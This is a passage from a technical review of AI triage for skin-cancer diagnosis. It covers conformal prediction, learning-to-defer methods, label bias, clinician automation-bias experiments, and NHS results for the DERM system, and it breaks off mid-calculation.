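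A developer can get a guarantee for melanoma by calibrating on melanomas alone. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 melanomas, and with exactly 99, the cutoff is the lowest melanoma probability in the set. If one of the 99 is an ordinary mole that a pathologist misdiagnosed as melanoma, the network may have given it a melanoma probability close to zero. Melanoma would then appear on nearly every list, and the clinic would defer nearly every patient. A larger calibration set would make the cutoff less sensitive to a single wrong label.

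Labels based on a majority vote, by contrast, make the lists too short, which is why Stutz's lists of skin conditions missed their coverage target. Stutz's remedy is to draw several labels at random for each calibration image, in proportion to the experts' opinions. If those opinions are 60% nevus and 40% melanoma, ten draws will contain four melanomas on average. The remedy raised coverage to the 73% target, but the average list grew from 2.66 diagnoses to 4.57.

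The proven guarantee for this version is weaker than the measured result. With several draws per image and a 73% target, Stutz could prove only 46% coverage. Another version of the method almost restores the full guarantee. Both guarantees apply only to the experts' opinions, which may be wrong.

A long list of possible diagnoses is of little use to a doctor. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, tested a way to shorten prediction lists on everyday photographs in 100 categories, where one network listed more than 15 categories for a fifth of the images. They passed some cases to a person, then calibrated on the rest. The lists for the remaining cases became shorter and kept their guaranteed rate of including the correct label, but the method still needs a good rule for choosing which cases to pass on.

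### Learning to defer

The methods described so far use only information about the network. But a doctor's review adds little when a case is hard for the doctor, whether it is hard or easy for the network. Learning to defer accounts for this by also estimating the doctor's chance of being right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. Let q be the doctor's chance of being right on lesions that look like this one, and let c be the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer if

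q − c > the probability of the most likely diagnosis.

Suppose the network is 80% confident, is right about 80% of such lesions, and c is 0.05. It should defer if the doctor would be right about 90% of them, but not if the doctor would be right about 83%. If missed cancers are worse than false alarms, the clinic has to compare expected harm instead. The 1-in-950 threshold is based on this comparison, but it assumes the doctor finds 95% of each kind of cancer. A learned rule would estimate that percentage separately for different kinds of lesion.

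To train such a system, a developer adds a "defer" output to the network alongside the diagnoses. For each training image, the Mozannar–Sontag loss is

L = −log p(correct diagnosis) − [doctor was right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the doctor was right and 0 if not. If the label is melanoma and the doctor diagnosed a nevus, training raises only the melanoma output. If the doctor also diagnosed melanoma, training pushes up both the melanoma and the defer outputs, which compete because all the outputs must add up to one.

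With enough data and a flexible enough network, the defer output approaches q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that the doctor is right, and each diagnosis's output approaches its true probability divided by 1 + q. If q is 0.9 and the two diagnoses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the defer output is about 0.47 and the diagnosis outputs are about 0.42 and 0.11. The defer output is the highest, as the rule requires when consulting the doctor carries no penalty.

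Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together so that the classifier can specialise. In their example, a simple classifier can learn either of two groups of patients well but not both, so if the doctor is already excellent with one group, the classifier should learn the other. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a classifier will perform worst on the cases it normally hands to doctors, which it will have to decide itself if too few doctors are available.

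Alves and colleagues therefore train the two parts separately. Their system estimates each expert's chance of error, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's daily capacity. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests on financial fraud with nine simulated analysts. A dermatology service would need both features, since some of its errors do more harm than others and its appointments are limited.

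The original loss can give impossible estimates of the probability that the doctor is right, a problem for a clinic that wants to know how much to trust the doctor. Verma and Nalisnick point out that this probability, q, should be recoverable from the trained network as p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)), but this exceeds 1 whenever p(defer) is above one half. In a test on everyday images, 39.4% had values above 1. Verma and Nalisnick replaced the competing outputs with separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each diagnosis and one for whether the expert is right. On HAM10000, this reduced the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the expert's errors from 26.7 to 8.0, without making the system less accurate.

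The "expert" in that test was another neural network, with 74% accuracy. It also received information about each patient and lesion, apparently including how the diagnosis was confirmed. In HAM10000, that would reveal part of the diagnosis, because only benign lesions could get a label without a biopsy. A dermatologist would not have this information and might make quite different mistakes.

The theoretical paper *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that the early losses may also fail to find a perfect division of work between the network and the expert, even when one is possible with the chosen type of network.

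Learned rules can also be unstable. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested two on images with two possible labels. Both began by deferring images the classifier got wrong, but one became much less selective after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. One rule learned to defer mainly positive images, whether or not the classifier was right about them. Small changes to the threshold sometimes made a system defer everything.

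### CoDoC: learning from a finished system's scores

A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial classifier, but CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, works with a classifier's output alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) train it on past cases with the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and a reference diagnosis (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*).

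CoDoC estimates how the classifier's scores are distributed in four groups, defined by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. It uses these distributions to calculate whether the clinician or the classifier would do better at each score, given a chosen weighting of sensitivity against specificity. It defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician would do better. When few of the past patients had the disease, many cutoffs can fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths the distributions to avoid choosing a cutoff by chance.

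Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on breast X-rays and on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but not on skin. In British breast screening, two people read each X-ray and a third can settle disagreements. On stored X-rays from 25,856 women, CoDoC with this system as its backup had a sensitivity of 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for the readers without AI, and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 96.1%. By these figures, CoDoC gave about a fifth fewer false alarms (the abstract gives 25%). It also saved an average of 1.4 readings per case.

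For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial classifiers. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the other two classifiers' scores could have helped significantly. A clinic could run the same calculation on its own past cases before buying a deferral system.

CoDoC uses only the score, so it treats all lesions with the same score alike. A blurred picture of a mole and a sharp picture of an unusual melanoma might both score 0.2, even though a dermatologist would diagnose one of them much more accurately than the other.

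### A test with real readers

Many studies of learning to defer simulate the experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' opinions on 324 chest X-rays, recorded with and without AI assistance. The AI was 92.0% accurate and the unassisted radiologists were 91.9% accurate. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than using the AI for every case.

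Sun and colleagues then added the option of passing a case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The best version did equally well without the image, when given only the abnormality in question, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. It had therefore learned which reader to use for each abnormality rather than for each patient. A comparable rule for skin might send all suspected melanomas without pigment to a dermatologist, because ADAE did badly on them.

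No single radiologist had read all the images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readers' opinions into one average expert. A real clinic would pass each case to one person, whose strengths might differ from that average. On two larger collections, ordinary learning to defer did beat both the AI and the human readers, by 1.3 and 4.0 percentage points, but Sun and colleagues simulated the AI and the assisted readers in those tests.

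### Why the labels determine who gets the case

A deferral rule can learn when doctors are wrong only if their mistakes can be identified from the labels. If one dermatologist labels the training photographs and also serves as the expert, the expert always agrees with the labels, so q is 1 for every lesion. With the Mozannar–Sontag loss, the defer output then approaches one half, and no diagnosis can score higher than that. The system therefore defers every lesion whose diagnosis is at all uncertain, however bad the dermatologist's judgement is.

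If asking the doctor carries a penalty c, the system defers whenever its confidence is below 1 − c, which is Chow's threshold again. Learning where the doctor does well and badly, the demanding part of the method, therefore adds nothing to the decision about when to defer.

Using a panel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose three dermatologists each distinguish melanomas from moles correctly 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, and their majority vote becomes the label. Each panel member agrees with the label 79% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. An equally skilled dermatologist from outside the panel would agree with it only 61% of the time. A deferral rule trained on these labels would learn to defer to the panel members more readily than to the outsider.

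Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, designed a system for data without a final pathology result. They train it on a consensus estimated from the experts' labels and the classifier's predictions. They expect that, if unconstrained, the system would almost never let the AI decide alone, because experts generally do better than the AI. Training on labels derived from those same experts also favors deferring to them. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that makes the AI decide a chosen share of cases. This controls the doctors' workload, but it cannot identify which of the doctors' opinions were wrong.

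Biopsy labels can reveal doctors' mistakes, but only on lesions that someone chose to biopsy. Verification bias therefore distorts the doctor's measured accuracy as well as the AI's. If a doctor biopsies only suspicious lesions, every biopsied melanoma counts as a correct suspicion and every biopsied mole as a false alarm. The moles that the doctor correctly chose not to biopsy do not appear in the data.

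A rule trained on these lesions would tend to defer the ones most likely to be melanoma and leave the likely moles to the network. Its training data would also lack the melanomas the doctor overlooked, where a good network could help most. The distortion is milder if the doctor records a leading diagnosis before the biopsy, as in the German study, since doctors often remove lesions they think are probably harmless.

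Combining biopsy labels with expert labels creates a different bias. In DERM-003, the dermatologists were automatically counted as right about the 188 lesions that nobody biopsied. A deferral rule trained on such data would learn that dermatologists never make mistakes on ordinary-looking lesions. These are the lesions a clinic most wants to clear without review, and an overlooked melanoma would be among them.

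CoDoC's British breast-cancer data included 39 months of follow-up, long enough for many missed cancers to come to light. One of the American collections, by contrast, counted cancers only if a biopsy confirmed them within 120 days, and 13,780 of its 14,148 examinations came from patients who had no biopsy. To train a deferral rule for skin lesions, a clinic would ideally record the dermatologist's opinion before anyone saw the AI's result, biopsy the suspicious lesions and a sample of the others, and follow the remaining patients for years.

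Wrong or oversimplified labels can also distort the thresholds. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows that temperature scaling fitted to majority votes makes a network too confident about disputed cases. In an artificial example, experts split 70 to 30 over one group of cases, and the majority vote gave every case in the group the same label. Scaling reduced the calibration error measured against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error measured against the experts' actual opinions from 6.3% to 9.6%.

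A deferral system would then decide some of the cases that experts disagree on most, instead of handing them to a doctor. Fitting the temperature to the spread of expert opinions corrects this, and using one randomly chosen opinion per image matched the results of using all of them. For skin lesions, though, the evidence comes from simulated dermatologists.

### When deferral gains little

No deferral rule can be right about a case when the classifier and the doctor are both wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4% of cases, so a perfect rule would be 96% accurate. With the same individual accuracy but more overlap in their errors, both might be wrong on 15% of cases, which would lower the limit to 85%. Cino and colleagues found that networks and dermatologists tend to fail on the same skin images, so calculations that assume unrelated errors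 will exaggerate the benefit of deferral.

A dermatologist who sees the patient in person has more information than a photograph provides. But Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this extra information also makes it harder to decide when to defer. The deferral rule has to identify the cases on which the doctor is better than the classifier, and it may be unable to do so if the doctor's advantage comes from information the rule doesn't have.

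For example, two moles might look the same in photographs, with the classifier 80% likely to be right about each. One is an ugly duckling, unlike the patient's other moles, and a dermatologist would be right about it 95% of the time. The other patient's moles are all slightly odd, and the dermatologist would be right about that mole 60% of the time. A rule that uses only the photographs can learn only the dermatologist's average accuracy, 77.5%, so it leaves both moles to the classifier. Deferring only the first mole would raise the average accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, but the rule would need a picture of the patient's other moles.

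## Experiments on how doctors use AI advice

Developers usually design deferral rules from records of how accurate doctors were when they worked alone. But a doctor who receives a deferred case knows that an AI has already assessed it, and may judge it differently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Doctors can also make the opposite mistake, underreliance, and reject correct advice. To measure both, researchers ask doctors to diagnose the same pictures with and without an AI's output, often including some output the researchers know is wrong.

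### Which output helped, and whom

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler et al., 2020) describes one of the largest early experiments. Its 302 readers came from 41 countries, and more than half were qualified dermatologists. They sorted dermoscopic images into seven diagnoses, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of help. Three came from a neural network: a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often earlier readers had chosen each diagnosis.

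Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's seven probabilities. The earlier readers' choices also helped, but the malignancy score and the similar images did not. The malignancy score was at a disadvantage because the task was to name a diagnosis, and one number cannot distinguish a mole from an angioma. It might still help a doctor who only has to decide whether to biopsy. Readers spent 16.5 seconds per case with the similar images, compared with 4.6 with the probabilities, and increasingly ignored the images.

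The least experienced readers gained the most from AI advice. They changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, while experts changed theirs in 14.7%. Experts gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were confident.

The researchers then rearranged the probabilities for some images so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The 155 readers had a median gain of 9.5 points with the real output but a median loss of 6.3 points with the altered output, and even experts did worse with the altered output than they had unaided. When readers kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's top-ranked one, the network had usually ranked theirs second or third. Doctors may therefore be most likely to abandon a correct suspicion of melanoma when the network gives melanoma almost no probability, which is also when a threshold rule would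 clear the lesion.

### Good advice and bad advice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) counted how often dermatologists changed their diagnosis in each direction. Twelve German dermatologists each classified images of 100 biopsied lesions, 50 melanomas and 50 nevi. They later classified the same images again, this time seeing a neural network's diagnosis and its confidence. Their sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, while their specificity hardly changed, from 70.6% to 72.4%.

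The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 46% of cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and to the wrong answer in 39% of cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right. With only 12 dermatologists, this difference could be due to chance, so the results are little evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

The dermatologists' accuracy improved mainly because the AI was usually right when they disagreed with it. In 27% of all cases, the AI was right and the dermatologist was wrong, and in 10%, the AI was wrong and the dermatologist was right. Dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 46% of the first group, which raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points (0.27 × 0.46), and in 39% of the second, which lowered it by about 4 (0.10 × 0.39). At the same switching rates, an AI that was right in fewer than 46% of disagreements would have made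 the dermatologists less accurate.

A deferral system could easily fall below that level, because it sends doctors the cases its classifier is more likely to get wrong. On the 240 lesions in Heinlein's study where ADAE was least confident, its balanced accuracy was nine points below the dermatologists'. Showing them its diagnoses of those lesions would probably have done harm unless they had given the diagnoses little weight.

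The dermatologists in Maron's study gave advice only slightly less weight when the network was less confident. The network's average confidence was 72% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, so low confidence should have been a useful warning. But when the dermatologists disagreed with the network, its average confidence was 63% if they switched their answer and 54% if they did not. They also became more confident in mistakes the network shared, with their average confidence rising from 62% to 70% after they saw its answer.

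A larger experiment found instead that dermatologists relied too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw AI advice, which was deliberately wrong for five lesions, and could change their ratings. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

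Dermatologists whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384), while those whose first answer was right gave it up for wrong advice in 14% (82 of 569). Küper and colleagues report that correct advice moved the ratings more on average, but by these counts wrong advice was slightly more likely to change an answer. The scoring may explain some of this. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers came from dermatologists who were undecided.

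Both groups of dermatologists had heard that the AI was about 80% accurate, so its stated accuracy cannot explain why one group followed it so much more. Maron's 12 participants also co-authored the study and may have been unusually willing to use AI. In Küper's experiment, more experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the advice less.

Some of the strongest evidence of automation bias comes from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. In a clinic, a good classifier would be right many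 more times in a row between mistakes, which might make doctors trust it even more.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect AI recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### Primary care and dark skin

Family doctors and nurses can gain more from AI advice than dermatologists can, but they have less knowledge to check it with. In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, Jain, Way and colleagues (2021) tested 20 primary care doctors and 20 nurse practitioners on 1,048 stored cases from a teledermatology service. When Google's tool gave them a list of possible conditions, the doctors' agreement with a panel of three dermatologists rose from 48% to 58%, and the nurse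 practitioners' agreement rose from 46% to 58%.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Most of the study's 364 photographs showed inflammatory diseases, such as eczema and Lyme disease, rather than suspicious moles. The doctors entered up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI suggestion. Half the participants used a real network that was 47% accurate. The others used a simulated one, which the researchers had made 84% accurate by correcting many of the real network's mistakes.

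With the real network, the dermatologists' first diagnosis was right 36% of the time on the eight main diseases, up from 27%. The primary care doctors improved from 13% to 22%. With the 84% network, the primary care doctors were four percentage points more accurate than dermatologists working alone. Fewer than 2% of wrong suggestions replaced a correct first diagnosis. The design probably helped keep this share low, because doctors could add the suggestion to their list without giving up their own first choice.

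For some participants, the researchers moved the button for making the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom. These participants chose that option less often, and their accuracy with AI was 12 points lower among dermatologists and seven points lower among primary care doctors.

Before seeing any suggestion, the dermatologists were five points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and the primary care doctors three points less. The real network was about equally accurate on both, but its suggestions widened the primary care doctors' gap by another five points. An AI that passes a fairness test on its own can therefore still make care less equal. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors find it harder to rule out a wrong diagnosis on dark skin.

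Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that the gap shrank from 4.6 points to 2.9 when 153 primary care doctors used an AI that was about 79% accurate. Xu's team argues that accurate AI narrows the gap and weaker AI widens it. That is plausible, but the 1.7-point change is well within the margin of error.

### Explanations and the order of reading

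Xu's experiment also compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, and text written by GPT-4V, a language model now several generations old. A separate group of 623 people without medical training used them to distinguish melanomas from nevi.

The written explanations made these people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 without one. Wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 without. In one case, the AI called an atypical mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake with an observation that may have been accurate, that the mole's two halves did not match.

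For the primary care doctors, who had to name diseases from a much wider range, bare predictions raised accuracy by 25.8 points and written explanations by 17.7, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly affected them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students given the same task relied on the AI more. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. The result does not show that a dermatologist with a correct diagnosis would keep it after receiving wrong advice.

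Dermatologists may benefit more from AI explanations written in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that such explanations raised trust and confidence but did not improve accuracy over plain AI support. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) describes a later experiment with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, in which the explanations added 2.8 points of accuracy. However, participants had already seen the same images with plain AI, so some of that gain may have come from seeing them again.

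Xu's team also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. Average accuracy was about the same either way. But among primary care doctors given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. This is a crude measure of deference, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions and might have misdiagnosed those images anyway.

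The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Xu explains that a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind can check the AI's against it, while a novice may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

### Cases labelled "AI benign" or "AI unsure"

A classifier's label can change how suspicious a lesion must look before a doctor acts. Suppose a doctor biopsies lesions with at least a 3% risk of cancer and judges one to have a 10% risk. The doctor then learns that a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity has labeled it benign. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the odds of cancer fall about fourteenfold and the risk drops to 0.8%, so the doctor would not biopsy the lesion.

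That reasoning is sound on average but fails for the kinds of melanoma that the classifier usually misses, which a second read is meant to catch. If the reader treats the "benign" label as evidence, a cancer that the AI missed has to look more suspicious than usual to get a biopsy. Hiding the label would not help if the reader's queue contains only lesions that the AI cleared. A clinic could mix in some flagged lesions to make the label harder to guess.

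AI can also prevent unnecessary surgery by reassuring doctors that a lesion is benign. Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 doctors the records of lesions without telling them that they had already examined those lesions in person. After seeing the network's probabilities, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring in seven of 45 decisions about benign lesions. The researchers report no increase in errors on cancers, but the sample had only 42 malignant lesions, too few to rule out a small increase.

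A false alarm can instead lower a doctor's threshold for calling a scan abnormal. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine radiologists on brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the marks but only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the marks.

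The best evidence on how doctors respond to an "AI unsure" message comes from hospital medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table gives results for the diagnoses on which the AI was wrong or deferred.

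| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message to mean the AI was offering no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some nevertheless took it as a sign that the condition was absent. Others may have focused on the conditions that still had a visible prediction, which would not happen with a single benign-or-malignant question.

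The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the later misses. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had. Training might help, although the experienced group also included more physicians.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that the information people received when an AI deferred also significantly changed how accurately they classified wildlife photographs. The experiment varied whether people learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Tests of deferral on stored cases, including CoDoC's, combine decisions that doctors and AI made separately, so they cannot detect such effects. If an "AI unsure" label made dermatologists miss more melanomas,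 those tests would overstate the benefit of deferral.

### Scoring doctors against biopsy or against other doctors

The reported benefit of AI advice depends on which diagnoses a study counts as correct. The table compares the main skin experiments. It also includes a test of the PanDerm model from *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), in which 37 clinicians diagnosed 128 conditions.

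| Experiment | Readers | Reference standard | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues | Dermatologists | Biopsy for every lesion | 65.0% | 73.6% |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Mostly dermatologists | Pathology for 52% of the image collection | 63.6% | 77.0% |
| Jain and colleagues | Primary care doctors | Panel of three dermatologists | 48% | 58% |
| Groh and colleagues, 47% network | Dermatologists | Source diagnosis, checked by dermatologists | 27% | 36% |
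| PanDerm test, any of three diagnoses | Dermatology staff and generalists | Dermatologists' scoring | 54% | 63.4% |

When a panel of dermatologists supplies the reference diagnosis, following the AI can count as an improvement even if it leads the doctor to miss a cancer. Suppose a family doctor suspects a melanoma, but the panel and the AI both mistake it for a mole. If the doctor switches to "mole", the change is scored as a correction, although a biopsy would show that the doctor's first answer was right.

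Jain's team also checked the biopsied cases, using the categories benign, precancerous and malignant. The doctors' agreement with biopsy rose by three points, which could be chance, and the nurses' rose by eight. These gains are smaller than the 10 and 12 points measured against the panel. But the two measures are not directly comparable, because choosing among three categories is easier than naming the disease and leaves less room to improve.

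Doctors can diagnose most rashes from an examination and the patient's history, so a dermatologist's diagnosis is often the best reference available. Groh's reference diagnoses are therefore reasonable for most of the diseases tested, but the results are weak evidence about melanoma. Automation bias could also affect biopsy labels if pathologists start using AI. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that wrong AI advice could lead pathologists to make clinically important errors, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

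### What readers in an experiment do not face

These experiments were too short to show whether doctors lose skill when they use AI every day. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (2026) warns that overreliance could weaken dermatologists' ability to recognise patterns, but this is an untested opinion. To find out, researchers could test how well dermatologists perform without AI before and after months of routine use, and compare them with a similar group who had not used it.

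People can also learn diagnostic signs from AI. Tschandl's team noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the skin around actinic keratoses, which is often sun-damaged. They taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and the students' accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

Missing a melanoma in an online test harms nobody, but in a clinic, the fear of missing one might make a doctor more likely to overrule an AI that classifies a lesion as benign, or more willing to follow one that classifies it as malignant. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger in practice. Hospital records of how often second readers overturn the AI's decisions provide more direct evidence.

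The experiments also differ from clinical practice in workload and in how common cancer is. The clinicians in Jabbour's study reviewed nine cases in about 20 minutes, and the dermatologists in Maron's study knew that half their lesions were melanomas. A second reader in a clinic might examine more than 200 cleared lesions for every cancer among them, at the end of a full day's work. Boredom and time pressure could make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer, but a busy doctor might also ignore a tool that takes too long to use.

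Most participants also had only a picture and perhaps a few details about the patient. They could not ask whether a mole had changed, and no worried patient was asking them to remove it. Karolinska University Hospital's *AI-Augmented Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Teledermatoscopy* is a randomised study of how much clinicians rely on AI when assessing real referrals. Its participants face real consequences and a clinical workload, but they still judge the lesion without the patient in the room.

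## Results from routine use in the English health service

Hospital records of second reads come mainly from DERM, the Skin Analytics system. English hospitals began piloting it in 2020, as urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer were rising. There were about 159,000 such referrals in 2009/10, and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports over 650,000 in 2023/24. For most of DERM's time in use, a dermatologist has checked every discharge it proposed, so hospitals can count how often the dermatologist disagreed and how many cancers the dermatologist caught.

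### From referral to discharge

A family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient urgently. At a hospital that uses DERM, the patient first visits a photography clinic, where a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant records their medical history and photographs each lesion with a smartphone. One photograph shows where the lesion is, one is a close-up, and one is taken through a dermoscopic lens. DERM analyses only the dermoscopic image.

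The same member of staff checks whether DERM can be used. The patient must be an adult with no more than three suspicious lesions, each small enough to fit within the 15 mm lens. Staff exclude open sores, lesions that have already been biopsied, lesions they would have to photograph through hair, tattoos or scars, and lesions on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes or under a nail. Excluded patients stay on the urgent pathway, and a hospital dermatologist reviews their pictures.

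DERM gives each remaining lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease, actinic keratosis, atypical nevus or benign. It assigns the most serious diagnosis that crosses its threshold, even if another is more likely. For example, a lesion that is probably a seborrheic keratosis but also crosses the melanoma threshold is labelled melanoma. The melanoma label is therefore a warning that the lesion may be melanoma, and in one set of results from Birmingham, only 58 of the 540 lesions with that label were melanomas.

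If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway, with advice to keep watching the lesions and seek help if they change. If it labels any lesion otherwise, a hospital dermatologist reviews the pictures and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy, an appointment or nothing further. In the early years, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics also gave each proposed discharge a second read within 48 hours, using the smartphone pictures and the patient's history, and could send the case on to the hospital.

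### Two hospitals and two versions

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe 14,500 patients referred to hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Skin Analytics' DERM software assessed 10,925 of them. The company replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022. It set the thresholds of both versions to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and precancerous lesions.

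| | Birmingham, version A | West Suffolk, version A | Birmingham, version B | West Suffolk, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 133 of 140 | 32 of 33 | 58 of 58 | 18 of 18 |
| Cancers labelled as a cancer | 722 of 752 | 149 of 150 | 178 of 180 | 68 of 68 |
| Benign lesions cleared | 49.4% | 40.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |
| Patients marked for discharge | 1,393 | 168 | 1,486 | 297 |
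| Discharges the second reader overturned | 502 (36%) | 81 (48%) | 588 (40%) | 146 (49%) |
| Cancers found among those overturned | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Version B cleared many more benign lesions than version A and did not clear any known cancer. It labelled two basal cell carcinomas as Bowen's disease, but that label also sends the patient to a dermatologist. However, version B cleared more of the precancerous lesions and atypical nevi. If these and the cancers all count as lesions that need referral, the share of them that DERM flagged fell from 93.4% with version A to 87.4% with version B in Birmingham, and from 94.9% to 89.5% in West Suffolk.

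A pathologist confirmed every cancer in these figures, but a dermatologist's opinion was enough to classify a lesion as benign. This difference, called differential verification, tends to make accuracy look better than it is. The dermatologists could also see DERM's result. Thomas and colleagues think this is unlikely to have swayed them, because doctors are generally sceptical of AI. Second readers rejected two in five of DERM's proposed discharges, which supports that view.

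The results for dark skin are too sparse to be informative. Only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients in the two darkest Fitzpatrick groups, and they included one basal cell carcinoma and one case of Bowen's disease.

### What the second read caught

Across both versions, the second readers overturned 1,317 of 3,344 proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists then reviewed the pictures and discharged 476 of those 1,317 patients anyway, more than a third. But the second readers also caught 12 cancers, all in patients whom version A had marked for discharge. That is about one in every 130 of version A's proposed discharges.

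Thomas and colleagues state in their discussion that 1.2% of the overturned version A cases were cancers. That figure is for West Suffolk alone (1 in 81). The figure for the two hospitals together is 2.1% (12 in 583).

With version B, the second read found no cancers among the 1,783 patients marked for discharge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that there is "sufficient evidence to support the removal of the second-read". To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that a proportion p of the patients DERM marks for discharge have cancer. The chance of finding none among 1,783 is

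(1 − p)¹⁷⁸³,

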